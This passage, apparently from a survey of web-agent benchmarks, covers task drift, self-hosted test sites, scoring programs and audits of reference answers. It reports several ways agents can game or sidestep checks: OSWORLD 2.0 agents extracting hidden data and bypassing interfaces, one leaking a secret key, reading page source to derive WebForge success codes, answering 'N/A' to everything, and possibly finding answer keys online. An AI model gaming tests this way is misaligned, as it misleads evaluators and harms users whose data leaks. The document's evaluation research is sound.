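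The answers to some tasks depend on the time of day. Akkil and colleagues changed a request for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now" into one for locksmiths open at 10 a.m. The answer no longer depends on whether the test runs at noon or midnight, but the request is slightly less natural.

Deleting a task takes even less work than changing its date. But every deletion changes the mix of tasks, and the tasks most likely to be deleted are those that depend on current information, which most need the live web. Deletion also lets developers drop tasks that are hard for their agent. Akkil and colleagues say that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use excluded as impossible were merely difficult. Pham-Dinh and colleagues guarded against this by basing every deletion on the website or the task's wording, never on whether an agent had solved the task.

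Xue and colleagues promise to replace any task that no longer works with a new one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark at 300 tasks, but someone has to write each replacement, and its difficulty matches only roughly. They measure difficulty by the number of steps a person needs and sort tasks into three bands, the hardest of which covers all tasks of 11 or more steps.

Pan and colleagues use software to find broken tasks before an agent attempts them. When someone records a task, the software stores each action, along with the page element it used, the text entered and the position on the screen. It later replays the sequence on the live site and reports any step that fails, and a person then checks the task. Repairing a task took about half as much human effort as creating it. At 18 repairs in three months, a year of upkeep would take about as much work as creating 36 new tasks,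 or about 7% of the effort of creating the original 542.

Replay works best if the scoring doesn't depend on small details of the page. Mind2Web-Live gives credit for milestones that every route to the goal must pass, such as choosing the adventure genre in a search for upcoming films on Rotten Tomatoes. It identifies most milestones by the page's web address, because a new layout easily breaks a reference to a particular button. Xue and colleagues object that sites change their addresses too. Replay can also miss a changed answer, since a page can load normally and pass every step but show a different number from last year.

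For facts that change often, the scoring program can look up the correct value when it scores the answer. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which the agent researches a subject online and produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. One task is to build an investment tracker, and the program compares the share prices in the spreadsheet with current market data. This avoids the manual updates that Vu and colleagues had to make to their changing answers.

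The weak point is now the program, which must find the right number on a page whose layout may change. If it reads the wrong number, it will mark a correct spreadsheet as wrong. Gill and colleagues admit their programs may break and have committed to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand periodically. Each task took 9 to 18 hours to build, including its program, so replacing all 20 would take 180 to 360 hours. They also plan to archive every version of the benchmark so readers can see which tasks an old score covers.

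Han suggests a measure that takes much less work: saving a dated and timed screenshot with each reference answer. This would help explain a mismatch, though it wouldn't repair anything. If the screenshot shows the reference answer but the live page shows a different one, the site has changed. If the screenshot doesn't match the reference answer, the writer made a mistake. A screenshot would also have shown which definition of global warming potential the writer had in mind. A person must still look at the evidence and decide whether to accept the agent's answer.

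Testing tasks soon after writing them also leaves less time for answers to change. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 420 tasks, each involving several websites, and say they tested each task about a week after writing it. They evaluated agents on 198 tasks, and even with a half-life of 2.2 years, only about one of those would break in a week. They also left out sites that block automated visitors or require a login, and avoided exact targets that change quickly. For instance, a task may ask for a price within a range and accept several answers.

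The short gap helps only the first round of tests. Xu and colleagues tested five commercial agents in November and December 2025, but their results also include DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026. Unless the team rechecked the tasks, that model was tested on a later version of the web than the commercial agents were. Xu and colleagues accept that absolute scores will drift, and they advise testers to report the test date with the score. They also publish the date they wrote each task and, where they can, links to archived pages, so that later testers can look for drift, though they can't undo it.

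### One benchmark, many repairs

WebVoyager's developers did not maintain it, so each company or research group that used it made its own repairs. Akkil and colleagues collected the details from published reports. The table's last column is a pessimistic recalculation that counts every dropped task as a failure.

| Agent | Tasks run | Reported success | Success out of all 643 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
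| Agent-E (first version) | 643 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81.4% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | Unknown | 87% | Unknown |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Unknown | 83.5% | Unknown |

Browser Use has the highest reported score in the table, but the recalculation puts it below Skyvern and Convergence. To match Skyvern, it would have had to solve 22 of the 55 tasks its developers left out, and the published scores don't show whether it would have.

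Skyvern's score has a different problem because its developers dropped only eight tasks but made others easier. One task originally asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating but now accepts 4.5 stars. An agent may have to go through several pages of results to find a five-star recipe, but it might find a 4.5-star one on the first page.

The teams also differed in how they ran and graded their tests. Agent-E's developers ran theirs from India and counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, while most of the others didn't report where they tested or how they treated CAPTCHAs. Browser Use's developers had people recheck the runs that an automatic grader had failed or could not decide, but not the runs it had passed, so the rechecks could only raise the score. Differences of two or three points between agents therefore mean little, and even larger ones are hard to interpret.

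Pham-Dinh and colleagues measured the effect of deleting tasks by scoring the same agent on the full and the reduced benchmark. It succeeded on 60.3% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks and on 69.2% of the 536 they kept. The gap of almost nine points comes entirely from the choice of tasks, as the agent had passed only 17 of the 107 deleted ones. On Online-Mind2Web, the same agent's success rate rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%, because it had passed about 4 of the 20 deleted tasks, which is close to its rate on the rest. The effect of a deletion depends on how many of the deleted tasks an agent had passed, so it varies from agent to agent, and no fixed correction can convert one team's score into another's.

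Akkil and colleagues made a common version with 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, the formula sets the dates, and the rules say when a tester may retry a task or help with a CAPTCHA. Operator scored 68.6% on this version, far below the 87% that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's unknown deletions may explain part of the difference, but Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and used stricter rules for success.

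They recommend officially removing any tasks that break in future from the benchmark and recalculating all earlier scores without them. This would keep old and new agents on the same tasks, but it requires each team to publish its result for every task, and most of the reports they reviewed gave little more than an overall success rate.

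## Self-hosted websites: how they are built and scored

Self-hosting a website avoids the site changes that break live tasks, but someone first has to build the site and decide what to include.

### WebArena in 2023 and now

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose the sites for *WebArena* by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picking out the four main kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing program code, and a content-management system, where a shop's owner edits products and orders. The code-sharing site runs GitLab itself, and the shop runs Adobe Magento with about 90,000 products from real online stores. The forum holds 127,390 posts sampled from Reddit. Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing its code, database and any other software it needs. Anyone can use the image to start an identical copy of the site, called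 a container, on their own computer.

The team made the benchmark's 812 tasks from 241 templates by swapping names and other details, so the tasks are less varied than their number suggests. The best agent in 2023, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a time, or from leaving it partly done, so an agent that read more carefully could beat their score.

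By mid-2026 the top score on the Steel.dev leaderboard was 74.3%, from WebTactix, an agent that runs on DeepSeek v3.2. Chance alone could move the students' score by about six points, so the best agents now seem to do about as well as the students. Steel, the company behind the leaderboard, warns that many scores come from a community list and that readers should check whether anyone has reproduced them. It can also be unclear which system a score describes. The 71.6% listed for OpAgent comes from a system that plans with Gemini 3 Pro and uses a second, specially trained model to find things on the page, but Steel notes that the OpAgent model available for download is a different one. Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the scoring program, which a later edition, WebArena Verified, tries to address.

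### One task from start to reset

One WebArena task is to post on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in NYC. The test has five steps.

1. The tester starts the forum from its original image. It holds the same posts and users as in every other run, and the agent is already logged in to the same account.
2. The agent reads the request and works in a browser. It has to find the New York section, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The forum saves the post in its database.
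3. A scoring program finds the result. It looks up the address of the newest post, opens that page and extracts the text. For other tasks, it may query the database directly.
4. The program compares what it found with what the task's author expected. The address must contain "/f/nyc", and the text must contain "a car in NYC".
5. The tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The agent's post is gone.

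The third and fourth steps are an end-state check, which scores the agent by inspecting the data the website holds after the agent has finished. The agent's route and closing message don't affect the score. Kerboua and colleagues describe an agent in WebArena-Pro that was asked to create a sales order and reached its step limit after filling in the form. The order was on the screen, marked "Not Saved", but it wasn't in the database. A judge looking at the last screenshot might have passed the agent.

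The forum check can still reject correct posts and accept incorrect ones. It would reject the question "Do I need a car when visiting New York City?" because it doesn't contain the expected words, but accept a post in the same section offering "a car in NYC" for sale. The check also covers only what its author listed, so it would not detect if the agent had deleted somebody else's post while doing the task.

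Skipping the fifth step can make the reference answers to later tasks wrong, though it is easy to skip because many tasks only read from the site and leave nothing to undo. For example, another WebArena task asks when the user last bought shampoo. If an agent bought shampoo in an earlier task and nobody reset the shop, the reference answer would be out of date. This is the same drift that affects live websites, except that the tester's own agents cause it. According to Kerboua and colleagues, WebArena and its closest successors carry such changes over from one task to the next, whereas WebArena-Pro starts a fresh container for every task.

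### Matching an answer

When a task ends in a reply instead of a change to the site, WebArena's program compares the reply with a reference answer, using one of three rules. The requests and reference answers in the table are from Zhou and colleagues. The last column gives made-up examples of what can go wrong.

| Rule | Request | Reference answer | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply must be identical | Name the customer with the most cancellations | Samantha Jones | Fails "Her name is Samantha Jones" |
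| Reply must include the reference | Find the name and email for a phone number | Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com | Passes a reply that lists every customer |
| GPT-4 decides whether the meaning is the same | Compare walking and driving times | Walking 2h58min, driving 21min | Passes a reply that GPT-4 misreads |

The third rule uses a language model again, but only for a very small task. GPT-4's judgments matched the team's on 39 of 40 answers, and it made no mistakes on 1,800 dates and durations written in different formats.

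None of the rules distinguishes answers the agent found from answers it guessed, which matters most for deliberately impossible tasks. In one, the agent must find the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't give, so the correct reply is "N/A". The published success rates imply that about 36 of the 812 tasks are of this kind. A program that answered "N/A" to everything without opening a page would have scored about 4.4%, not far below the 5.05% of the weakest model Zhou and colleagues tested.

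### Checkpoints, codes and event logs

For longer jobs, a single pass or fail gives little information. Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *OSWORLD 2.0*, test agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank. (The stand-in for Gmail is called MailHub, so that an agent that closes its tab won't go looking for the real Gmail.)

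Each site built on the team's framework stores its state as JSON, a text format of labelled values. The site identifies each agent by a cookie and keeps a separate state for each one, so many agents can use it at once without affecting one another. The tester writes the starting state, and the agent works through the site's pages. The scoring program then checks the final state and any files the agent uploaded against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most checkpoints are exact, but language models decide 11.53% of the total score, for example by judging whether an email suits its context. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

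Because testers control the state, they can also change it during a run. In ten of the tasks, new information such as an email or chat message arrives while the agent is working. In one of these, the agent is filling in a purchase order when its manager raises the budget and switches to a different approved vendor. An agent that doesn't check its messages again will submit the wrong order.

Checkpoints can leave loopholes. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. To find such loopholes, and correct work that the program would mark down, *OSWORLD 2.0* had two people do each task and then studied runs by several agents. Even so, the final state often doesn't show how an agent reached it. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents extracted hidden data from the applications in about 14% of tasks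 and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. The program also misses harm outside the checkpoints unless someone writes a separate check for it. For example, one agent uploaded a project to GitLab as requested, along with a secret key in one of its files.

An end-state check needs access to the site's data. WebForge, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, avoids this need by using sites that record the agent's actions in the browser's own storage and display a code computed from the accumulated result. The agent reports the code, and a language model compares it with the expected one. Booking the flight from Seattle to Boston could work the same way. The confirmation code would depend on the date, the flight and the number of bags, so anyone could detect a booking for the wrong day by comparing its code with the expected one.

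However, the whole site runs in the agent's browser, including the program that computes the code. Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data and make the program hard to read. They also display misleading codes after mistakes, so getting a code doesn't prove success. An agent that read the page's source could still, in principle, work out the right code without doing the task, because the browser has to be able to decrypt the data.

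Emelyanov and colleagues score the steps as well as the result. Their six mock sites in WebPageBench log an event whenever an agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a fare or adding an item to the basket. Each task lists the events that must appear, 3.4 on average, and all of them must match. In one rail task, an agent that picks the wrong fare fails even though it meets six of the seven conditions. For quantities, the last event counts, so an agent that adds two items and then a third fails a request for two. The scoring program never reads the text on the page, so it works equally well in any language (the sites are in Russian).

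For most other details, any matching event is enough. An agent that chose the right city and then switched to a wrong one would still meet the condition for the city, unless a later event also recorded the city. Because the conditions list only what must happen, an unwanted extra purchase may go unnoticed.

WebPageBench's mock booking pages don't accept past dates, just as real ones don't. Before each run, if the earliest date in a task has passed, the software moves all the task's dates forward by the same number of days. It changes them in both the request and the conditions, so users don't have to repair tasks by hand as they do with WebVoyager.

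### Making a site fully deterministic

A hosted site can still behave differently from run to run if its software uses random numbers, for instance to invent customers or shuffle recommendations. Programmers prevent this by starting the random-number generator from a fixed number, called a seed, so that it produces the same sequence every time. Emelyanov and colleagues used a script with the seed 42 to replace 75 authors' names and 229 book titles with invented ones. Every tester gets the same catalogue, and because the books don't exist, they can't have appeared in a model's training data.

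*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten deterministic sites, where a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Software generates each task together with the site's contents. For a request to add a certain bag to the cart, it might set a maximum price of $300 and a minimum rating of 3.5, then fill the shop so that exactly one bag meets every condition. It can also add near misses, such as a bag with the same name and price but a different seller, a difference the agent can see only by opening the bag's page.

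This guarantees a unique answer because Chung and colleagues' software created every bag in the shop. The writer of an inverted question can't guarantee that.

The site also keeps a hidden record of each state the agent passes through. In one task, an agent must find a message from Finley Clark and react with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message, and another found it but added the wrong emoji. Both scored zero, but the record shows that they failed for different reasons. Across a whole benchmark, these records also show where agents tend to fail. Two small agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, completed 37.1% and 34.4% of the tasks. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl was more likely to finish correctly after finding it (78.6% against 73.9%). The best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 85.3% of the tasks.

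### Websites built by machine

Building sites by hand limits how many a benchmark can have. WebForge has AI agents do all the work, in four stages.

- Plan: One language model drafts a task with settings that encourage unusual ideas. A second model checks the logic and difficulty and rewrites at least 30% to 50% of the draft.
- Generate: An agent builds the website, using images, product details and news text that it finds on real sites. It also writes the expected answer and a step-by-step solution.
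- Refine: Another agent checks the site against a list of rules and repairs it. It also adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and loading delays, which hosted sites usually lack.
- Validate: A fourth agent opens the site in a real browser and follows the written solution. The task passes if the reasoning holds up and the agent reaches the expected answer within 50 actions.

Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks this way and kept 934 (74%). The other 326 had automatically built sites with faults that appeared only when someone tried to use them, such as a missing button needed for the solution.

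The solvability check confirms that the solution and answer written by the same stage match. It is much weaker evidence that no other answer would be reasonable, because the validating agent already knows which answer to expect. It may also remove some good tasks if the agent can't operate a working site.

The results rank the models much as one would expect, and scores fall steadily with difficulty.

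| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 934 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.4% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 85.7% | 74.7% | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 84.4% | 73.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.9% | 31.1% | 59.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, without screenshots | 80.1% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

Newer models have replaced all of these and would probably score higher. The last row is more lasting evidence because it compares Gemini-3-Pro with and without screenshots on the same sites and tasks. The score fell by almost 17 points without screenshots, which shows how much the model gained from seeing the page as well as reading its code. The overall scores don't show how much harder the pop-ups and delays made the tasks.

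WebForge invents its sites, while *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) copies existing ones. Its software visits a real site, records how the pages look and what happens after each action, and builds a local version with its own data and a way to reset it. A second AI system, which can't edit the code, then compares the copy with the recordings. If the recordings show an error, the builder repairs it. If they are inconclusive, the software revisits the real site. This process produced copies of 244 websites, at a median of $1.60 per site in recorded model fees, excluding some calls and other expenses. The copies support 12,984 tasks that an agent has completed and a scoring program has accepted.

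The second system is necessary because the builder does not test its own work reliably. In 229 pairs of reports, the builder's own tests passed 219 times, but the independent check found well-supported faults in 39 of the pairs.

A copied site can also look right without working correctly. Xie and colleagues compared their automatic copies of five sites with versions that people had built using coding agents, for a project called WebHarbor. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, three people judged the automatic copy closer to the original 12 times and called the other two ties. But the automatic copies reproduced 75% of the functions tested, against 80% for WebHarbor, and passed 63.3% of all tests, against 76.7%. An agent that fails on such a copy may have pressed the right button on a page where the button doesn't work, so each task needs its own proof that it can be done.

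### Changing one thing at a time

WebArena-Pro is the broadest hand-written benchmark, with 300 tasks on 20 applications. Nine applications adapt open-source programs, and Kerboua and colleagues built the other eleven with AI assistance. In an abstract of the paper from earlier in 2026, the best score was 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the November version, GPT 6.1 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code both reach 62.3%.

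Better models explain only part of that rise. In the November tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% in a simple browser agent and 48.0% in OpenCode, a coding agent that can also run commands and edit files. The model, tasks and starting data were the same, so the software and tools around the model must account for nearly all of the 19-point difference. Kerboua and colleagues caution that the two setups differ in several ways, including how much computing they use per step, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

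Some WebArena-Pro tasks require the agent to listen to a song or watch a video, and the agent normally has tools that transcribe sound and extract still frames. On 43 tasks that can't be solved from titles or thumbnails, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.8% with the tools and 14.0% without them. Only the tools changed, so they caused the difference, though its exact size is uncertain with so few tasks.

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2023 by deleting the sentence in GPT-4's instructions that told it to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With the sentence included, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Deleting it raised success on possible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02%, although GPT-4 recognized fewer of the impossible ones. On live websites, altered pages or a temporary block could just as easily have caused a four-point change.

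WebPageBench uses the most precise version of this method. Its 152 tasks include 87 variants, nearly all of which change a single control on the page, for example by replacing a pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. The request and the conditions stay the same, so an agent that passes with the calendar and fails with the box has trouble with the box or something that comes with it. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't yet reported separate scores for the variants, so for now the design is only promising.

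### What a frozen site leaves unfixed

Hosting the site makes the agent's surroundings repeatable, but scores can still vary. The agents in the WebArena-Pro tests choose partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. The benchmark can change too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.0% in the earlier abstract, but in November it scored about 30% in the simple browser agent, with the same limit of 50 steps. Kerboua and colleagues don't explain the difference in either version, and the agent software, tasks or scoring may have changed in between. Scores therefore have to be reported with the benchmark edition and agent software as well as the model.

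The judge can change as well. WebArena's third matching rule uses a particular version of GPT-4, and once OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly. Kerboua and colleagues chose Qwen 3.6 27B as their judge partly because anyone can download and keep it. It agreed with people on 89.5% of individual criteria, about the same as two alternatives. Its errors can bias the result. For many criteria, the program checks the site's data first, then the agent's actions, then the judge's verdict, and the agent passes the criterion if any one of these checks succeeds. This accepts correct solutions that the author didn't foresee, but it also means that the judge can overturn a fail from the earlier checks but not a pass.

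Some requests would need a judge on any site. One WebArena-Pro task is to send Mike a message recommending a rock song for someone going through a breakup. A program can confirm that Mike got a message, but not that the song suits a breakup, because no database records that.

The choice of sites is a more basic limit. WebArena covers the kinds of site that its designers happened to use, and its map includes only the northeastern United States. They hosted their own sites partly to avoid CAPTCHAs, so a WebArena score doesn't measure how an agent handles them. *OSWORLD 2.0* says that some occupations are underrepresented because their work is hard to recreate, and that agents may learn the quirks of the hosted sites over time. Results from copies therefore support firm conclusions about why an agent succeeds or fails on those copies, but conclusions about other websites need separate tests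 on those live sites.

Automatic copying widens the choice of websites, but it captures only what a site sends to the browser. Xie and colleagues' software can record an airline's search form and the page that follows each click, but not the rules for raising a fare during checkout, because those stay on the airline's servers.

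## Audits of reference answers and scoring programs

Short-answer questions and tasks on self-hosted sites both depend on a reference answer and a rule for recognizing it, which people write in advance. Either can be wrong even if the facts and the website never change. Several teams have rechecked tasks that were supposed to be easy to verify and found errors of both kinds.

### Ten errors in 200 questions

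In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method for choosing the best of several answers an agent gives to the same question. A language model splits the question into separate requirements, about 13 for a typical BrowseComp question. It then looks for evidence that an answer meets each requirement and marks the requirement as supported, not found or contradicted. These records can also expose faulty questions, so the team used them to check 200 randomly chosen questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus.

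They looked for questions where the agent gave the reference answer but the model could not confirm some requirement, which suggests a false clue. They also looked for questions where two or more answers met every requirement. Two authors examined each flagged question independently and counted an error only if they agreed. They confirmed ten errors. Four questions had false clues, and six had more than one valid answer.

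One question with a false clue asks for the 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article whose author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal, an architecture award. The reference answer is *The Little Mermaid*, but the article's author and the medal winner are different people with the same name. Chen and colleagues found the same mistake in another BrowseComp question, about a book whose author supposedly returned to acting. This mistake is easy to make when writing a question backwards from its answer, since the writer may collect clues by searching for a name.

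One of the questions with several valid answers leads to a professional video-game player known as Teddy and asks which team he was on previously. The reference answer is Jin Air Green Wings, but Teddy had also played for Ever8 Winners and, briefly, for a team listed as Seoul. An agent that named either of those teams would be correct but scored as wrong.

In three of the six questions with several answers, the fault is milder because the answers are different names for the same person or place. Most graders would probably accept "Peaceful Valley Gardens" for a field recorded as "Peaceful Valley". They might not accept "Muhammad" as the first name of Muhammad Sadiq Malkani, because the reference answer is "Sadiq".

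Ten errors in 200 questions is 5%, but with only 200 questions, the true rate of errors this method detects could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The rate of all errors is probably higher, because Zhao and colleagues inspected only the flagged questions. The agent could expose a false clue only after giving the reference answer, which GPT-5-mini did on only about half the questions in a single attempt, and it could expose a second valid answer only by proposing both answers.

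The method is weakest at finding reference answers that are simply wrong. An agent has little reason to give such an answer, and a correct answer looks like an ordinary mistake. None of the ten errors was of this kind, but that is weak evidence that no such errors exist.

### Questions without documented evidence

Human checkers had also missed the ten errors earlier. Chen and colleagues looked for pages to support BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and ended up with 830 questions, a loss of 34%.

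| Step | Questions lost | Questions left | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask OpenAI's o3 model for supporting pages | 124 | 1,142 | Badly formatted output, or o3 was too unsure to answer |
| Download the pages | 137 | 1,005 | At least one page would not download or did not exist |
| Check the evidence by hand | 175 | 830 | Too little evidence, or a problem with the question |

The losses in the first two steps mostly show the limits of the tools, since o3 can miss a page that exists and software can fail to download a page that a person could open. In the third step, students looked for missing evidence for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question, but a longer search might have found it. The losses therefore don't mean that a third of BrowseComp is wrong.

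Chen and colleagues also removed 42 questions because they required distances from Google Maps, which a fixed collection of documents can't properly supply. These questions may be sound. Another 13 had ambiguous answers or more than one valid answer. One asks for the username of a story's author on an internet forum, but the forum credits three. Chen and colleagues also found questions with false clues but don't say how many.

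The 13 ambiguous questions make up only 1% of BrowseComp, but Zhao and colleagues found additional errors. If 5% of the 830 remaining questions are faulty, they add about 42, for a total of 55, or 4.3% of the original benchmark. This assumes that all the other excluded questions are sound, which is generous because a question with a false clue is especially hard to document.

### How errors cap a score

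Suppose that some of the reference answers are wrong and that an agent never happens to give one of the wrong ones. Its score will then be

score = true accuracy × (1 − share of wrong reference answers).

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 95%. An agent that is right 97% of the time scores 92.2%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 94.1%. A score of 91.5%, like GPT-6 Astra's on BrowseComp, would correspond to a true accuracy of about 96%. It would be 3.5 points below the highest possible score, although it appears to be 8.5 points below.

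Faulty questions also add random variation to scores. In a benchmark of 1,266 questions, a 5% fault rate means about 63 faulty questions. If each has two valid answers but the key lists only one, and an agent is equally likely to give either, two equally good agents would typically differ by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points on these questions alone, and occasionally by as much as 0.9. This adds to the chance variation that already makes the order of the top BrowseComp scores nearly meaningless.

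The errors that Zhao and colleagues confirmed would lower a perfect agent's score by less than 5 percentage points. In the four questions with false clues, the reference answer is still the intended one, and an agent can find it by tolerating a clue that doesn't fit. In the other six, the reference answer is one of two or three valid answers. An agent that chose among them at random would match the reference answer on 2.5 of the six on average, so it would miss 3.5 of the 200 questions and score about 98%.

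The real ceiling therefore depends largely on how many reference answers are wrong, which this audit was poorly suited to finding. A team of Claude Mythos 5 agents has a published score of 93.3% on BrowseComp, so at most about 6.7% of the reference answers can be wrong, unless the agents sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key. That could happen if they had found the key online.

### Matching the wrong string

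A scoring program can also be wrong when the reference answer is right. One WebArena task is to count a shop's successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The correct counts are 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a corrected edition of WebArena, includes a sample reply with the correct counts but with the months written as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". A program that looked for the words "January" and "February" would reject this reply.

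Now suppose another agent miscounts and reports 15 orders for March. A program that uses substring matching, which checks only whether the expected characters appear somewhere in the reply, will find "5" inside "15" and accept the wrong count. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, guards against this error and gives the example of "10" inside "100".

Zhou and colleagues intended WebArena's substring rule mainly for unordered lists and for answers where only certain key ideas matter. Later benchmarks have reused it, including *WebChoreArena* (2025), which tests agents on more tedious tasks.

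Making the rule stricter or looser doesn't solve the problem, because an exact match rejects "Jan" and a search for the right characters anywhere in the reply accepts 15. A type-aware comparison first identifies the kind of value. ServiceNow's program converts "Jan" and "January" to the same month and reads the counts as numbers, so it accepts "Jan" and rejects 15. It can also handle dates, currencies, web addresses and map coordinates.

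*TimeWarp* uses similar rules. Its scoring program ignores accents, capital letters and formatting, and treats "thirteen" as a number. When it searches for text within a reply, it matches only whole words, so "10" no longer matches "100". Whole-word matching alone would still accept "either 10 or 12", so the task's author may also list words that must not appear.

### WebArena Verified's repairs

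*WebArena Verified* describes a review of all 812 WebArena tasks. The reviewers repaired scoring rules that did not fit the tasks and rewrote ambiguous requests. They also replaced substring matching with type-aware comparisons and removed the language model that had judged some short answers.

An agent must now return a small form along with its work. The form states whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or just navigated to a page, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. In an example from ServiceNow, an agent asked to retrieve data opened the right page but never reported the data. The original program passed it because it checked only the page, but the new program fails it.

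The form also replaces "N/A", the old reply to impossible tasks, with specific reasons, such as the item not existing or the user lacking permission. This makes it somewhat harder to pass by giving up. The form makes the tasks slightly less realistic, since ordinary users don't ask for one, but ServiceNow says modern language models rarely have trouble filling it in.

The program uses a recording of the network traffic between the browser and the website to check what the agent did. The recording lists each request's address and type, and whether the server accepted it. For the task "Open my todos page", the program looks for a request to "/dashboard/todos". It doesn't need to find a particular button or piece of text on the page, so a new layout is less likely to break it.

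Because the recording is a file, anyone can score the run again without restarting the website. If someone finds a faulty scoring rule, the team can correct it and rescore old runs. Each result also includes checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the scoring program or the tasks, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same version.

Checking requests can cause a different kind of error. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent named Baya that can use a site's programming interface instead of its pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for, but the browser never sends the request that WebArena Verified expects, so the program doesn't count the task as a success. A check of the site's final state would find the post. The researchers therefore combined the corrected requests with WebArena's older outcome checks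 and tested Baya on 581 single-site tasks.

*Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 tasks because the team could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 required. WebArena Verified Hard, a subset of difficult tasks, has 137 tasks according to its paper's abstract and 258 according to ServiceNow's guide, so a score on it is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### How often scoring programs reject correct work

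*WebArena Verified* reports that its repairs cut false negatives (successful runs that a program marks as failures) by about 11% for the one agent tested. That figure doesn't show how common the errors were before the repairs. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly for the original scoring program in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 on a subset of 165 WebArena tasks in four setups, and people reviewed every run that the program had marked as a failure.

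| Setup | Program's score | Score after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Up to 15 steps, with written guides | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| Up to 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| Up to 25 steps, with written guides | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The program missed 9 to 14 successes in each setup, or 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes the review recognized. Some replies had the right meaning but the wrong format. In other runs, the agent changed the site correctly but the program did not detect the change, or the agent finished the task and then ended the run with an invalid command. In one run, GPT-5.5 correctly found that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but the run failed because its final commands were badly formatted.

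These errors can change the conclusion of an experiment. In runs without guides, the scoring program counted 49 successes with a 15-step limit and 43 with a 25-step limit, which suggested that allowing more steps made the agent worse. After review, the counts were 58 and 57. Each setup was run only once per task, so the remaining difference of one success is not meaningful.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only the runs that the program had marked as failures, so they could not find runs it had wrongly passed. Their corrections could therefore only raise the scores, and reviewing the passes too might reverse some of the increase. But Lù and colleagues, whose experts reviewed both successes and failures, also found that rule-based programs tend to report too few successes.

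### Why short answers still go to a language model

Type-aware comparison works well for months and prices, but many BrowseComp answers are names or titles. One reference answer is *In the Arms of Morpheus: The Tragic History of Laudanum, Morphine and Patent Medicines*. An agent that answers *In the Arms of Morpheus* has identified the book, but an exact comparison would reject its answer. Writers can't list every acceptable version of every title, so testers usually use an LLM judge to check whether the agent's answer means the same thing as the reference answer.

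As with the Korean questions, the judge in BrowseComp-Plus only has to compare the agent's final answer with the reference. Its instructions let it accept small differences in numbers but forbid it to solve the question or argue for another answer.

Comparing short answers is much more reliable than judging a trajectory. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini for this comparison, checked 200 of its decisions by hand, and disagreed with one. The verdicts of the trajectory judges that Xue and colleagues tested differed from human verdicts on about 14% to 26% of runs.

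That one disagreement in 200 measures how well the judge compares an answer with the reference answer, not whether the reference answer is correct. If an agent correctly says that Teddy used to play for Ever8 Winners, the judge should still mark it wrong, because the reference answer is Jin Air Green Wings. A person who compared the two names would agree with the judge.

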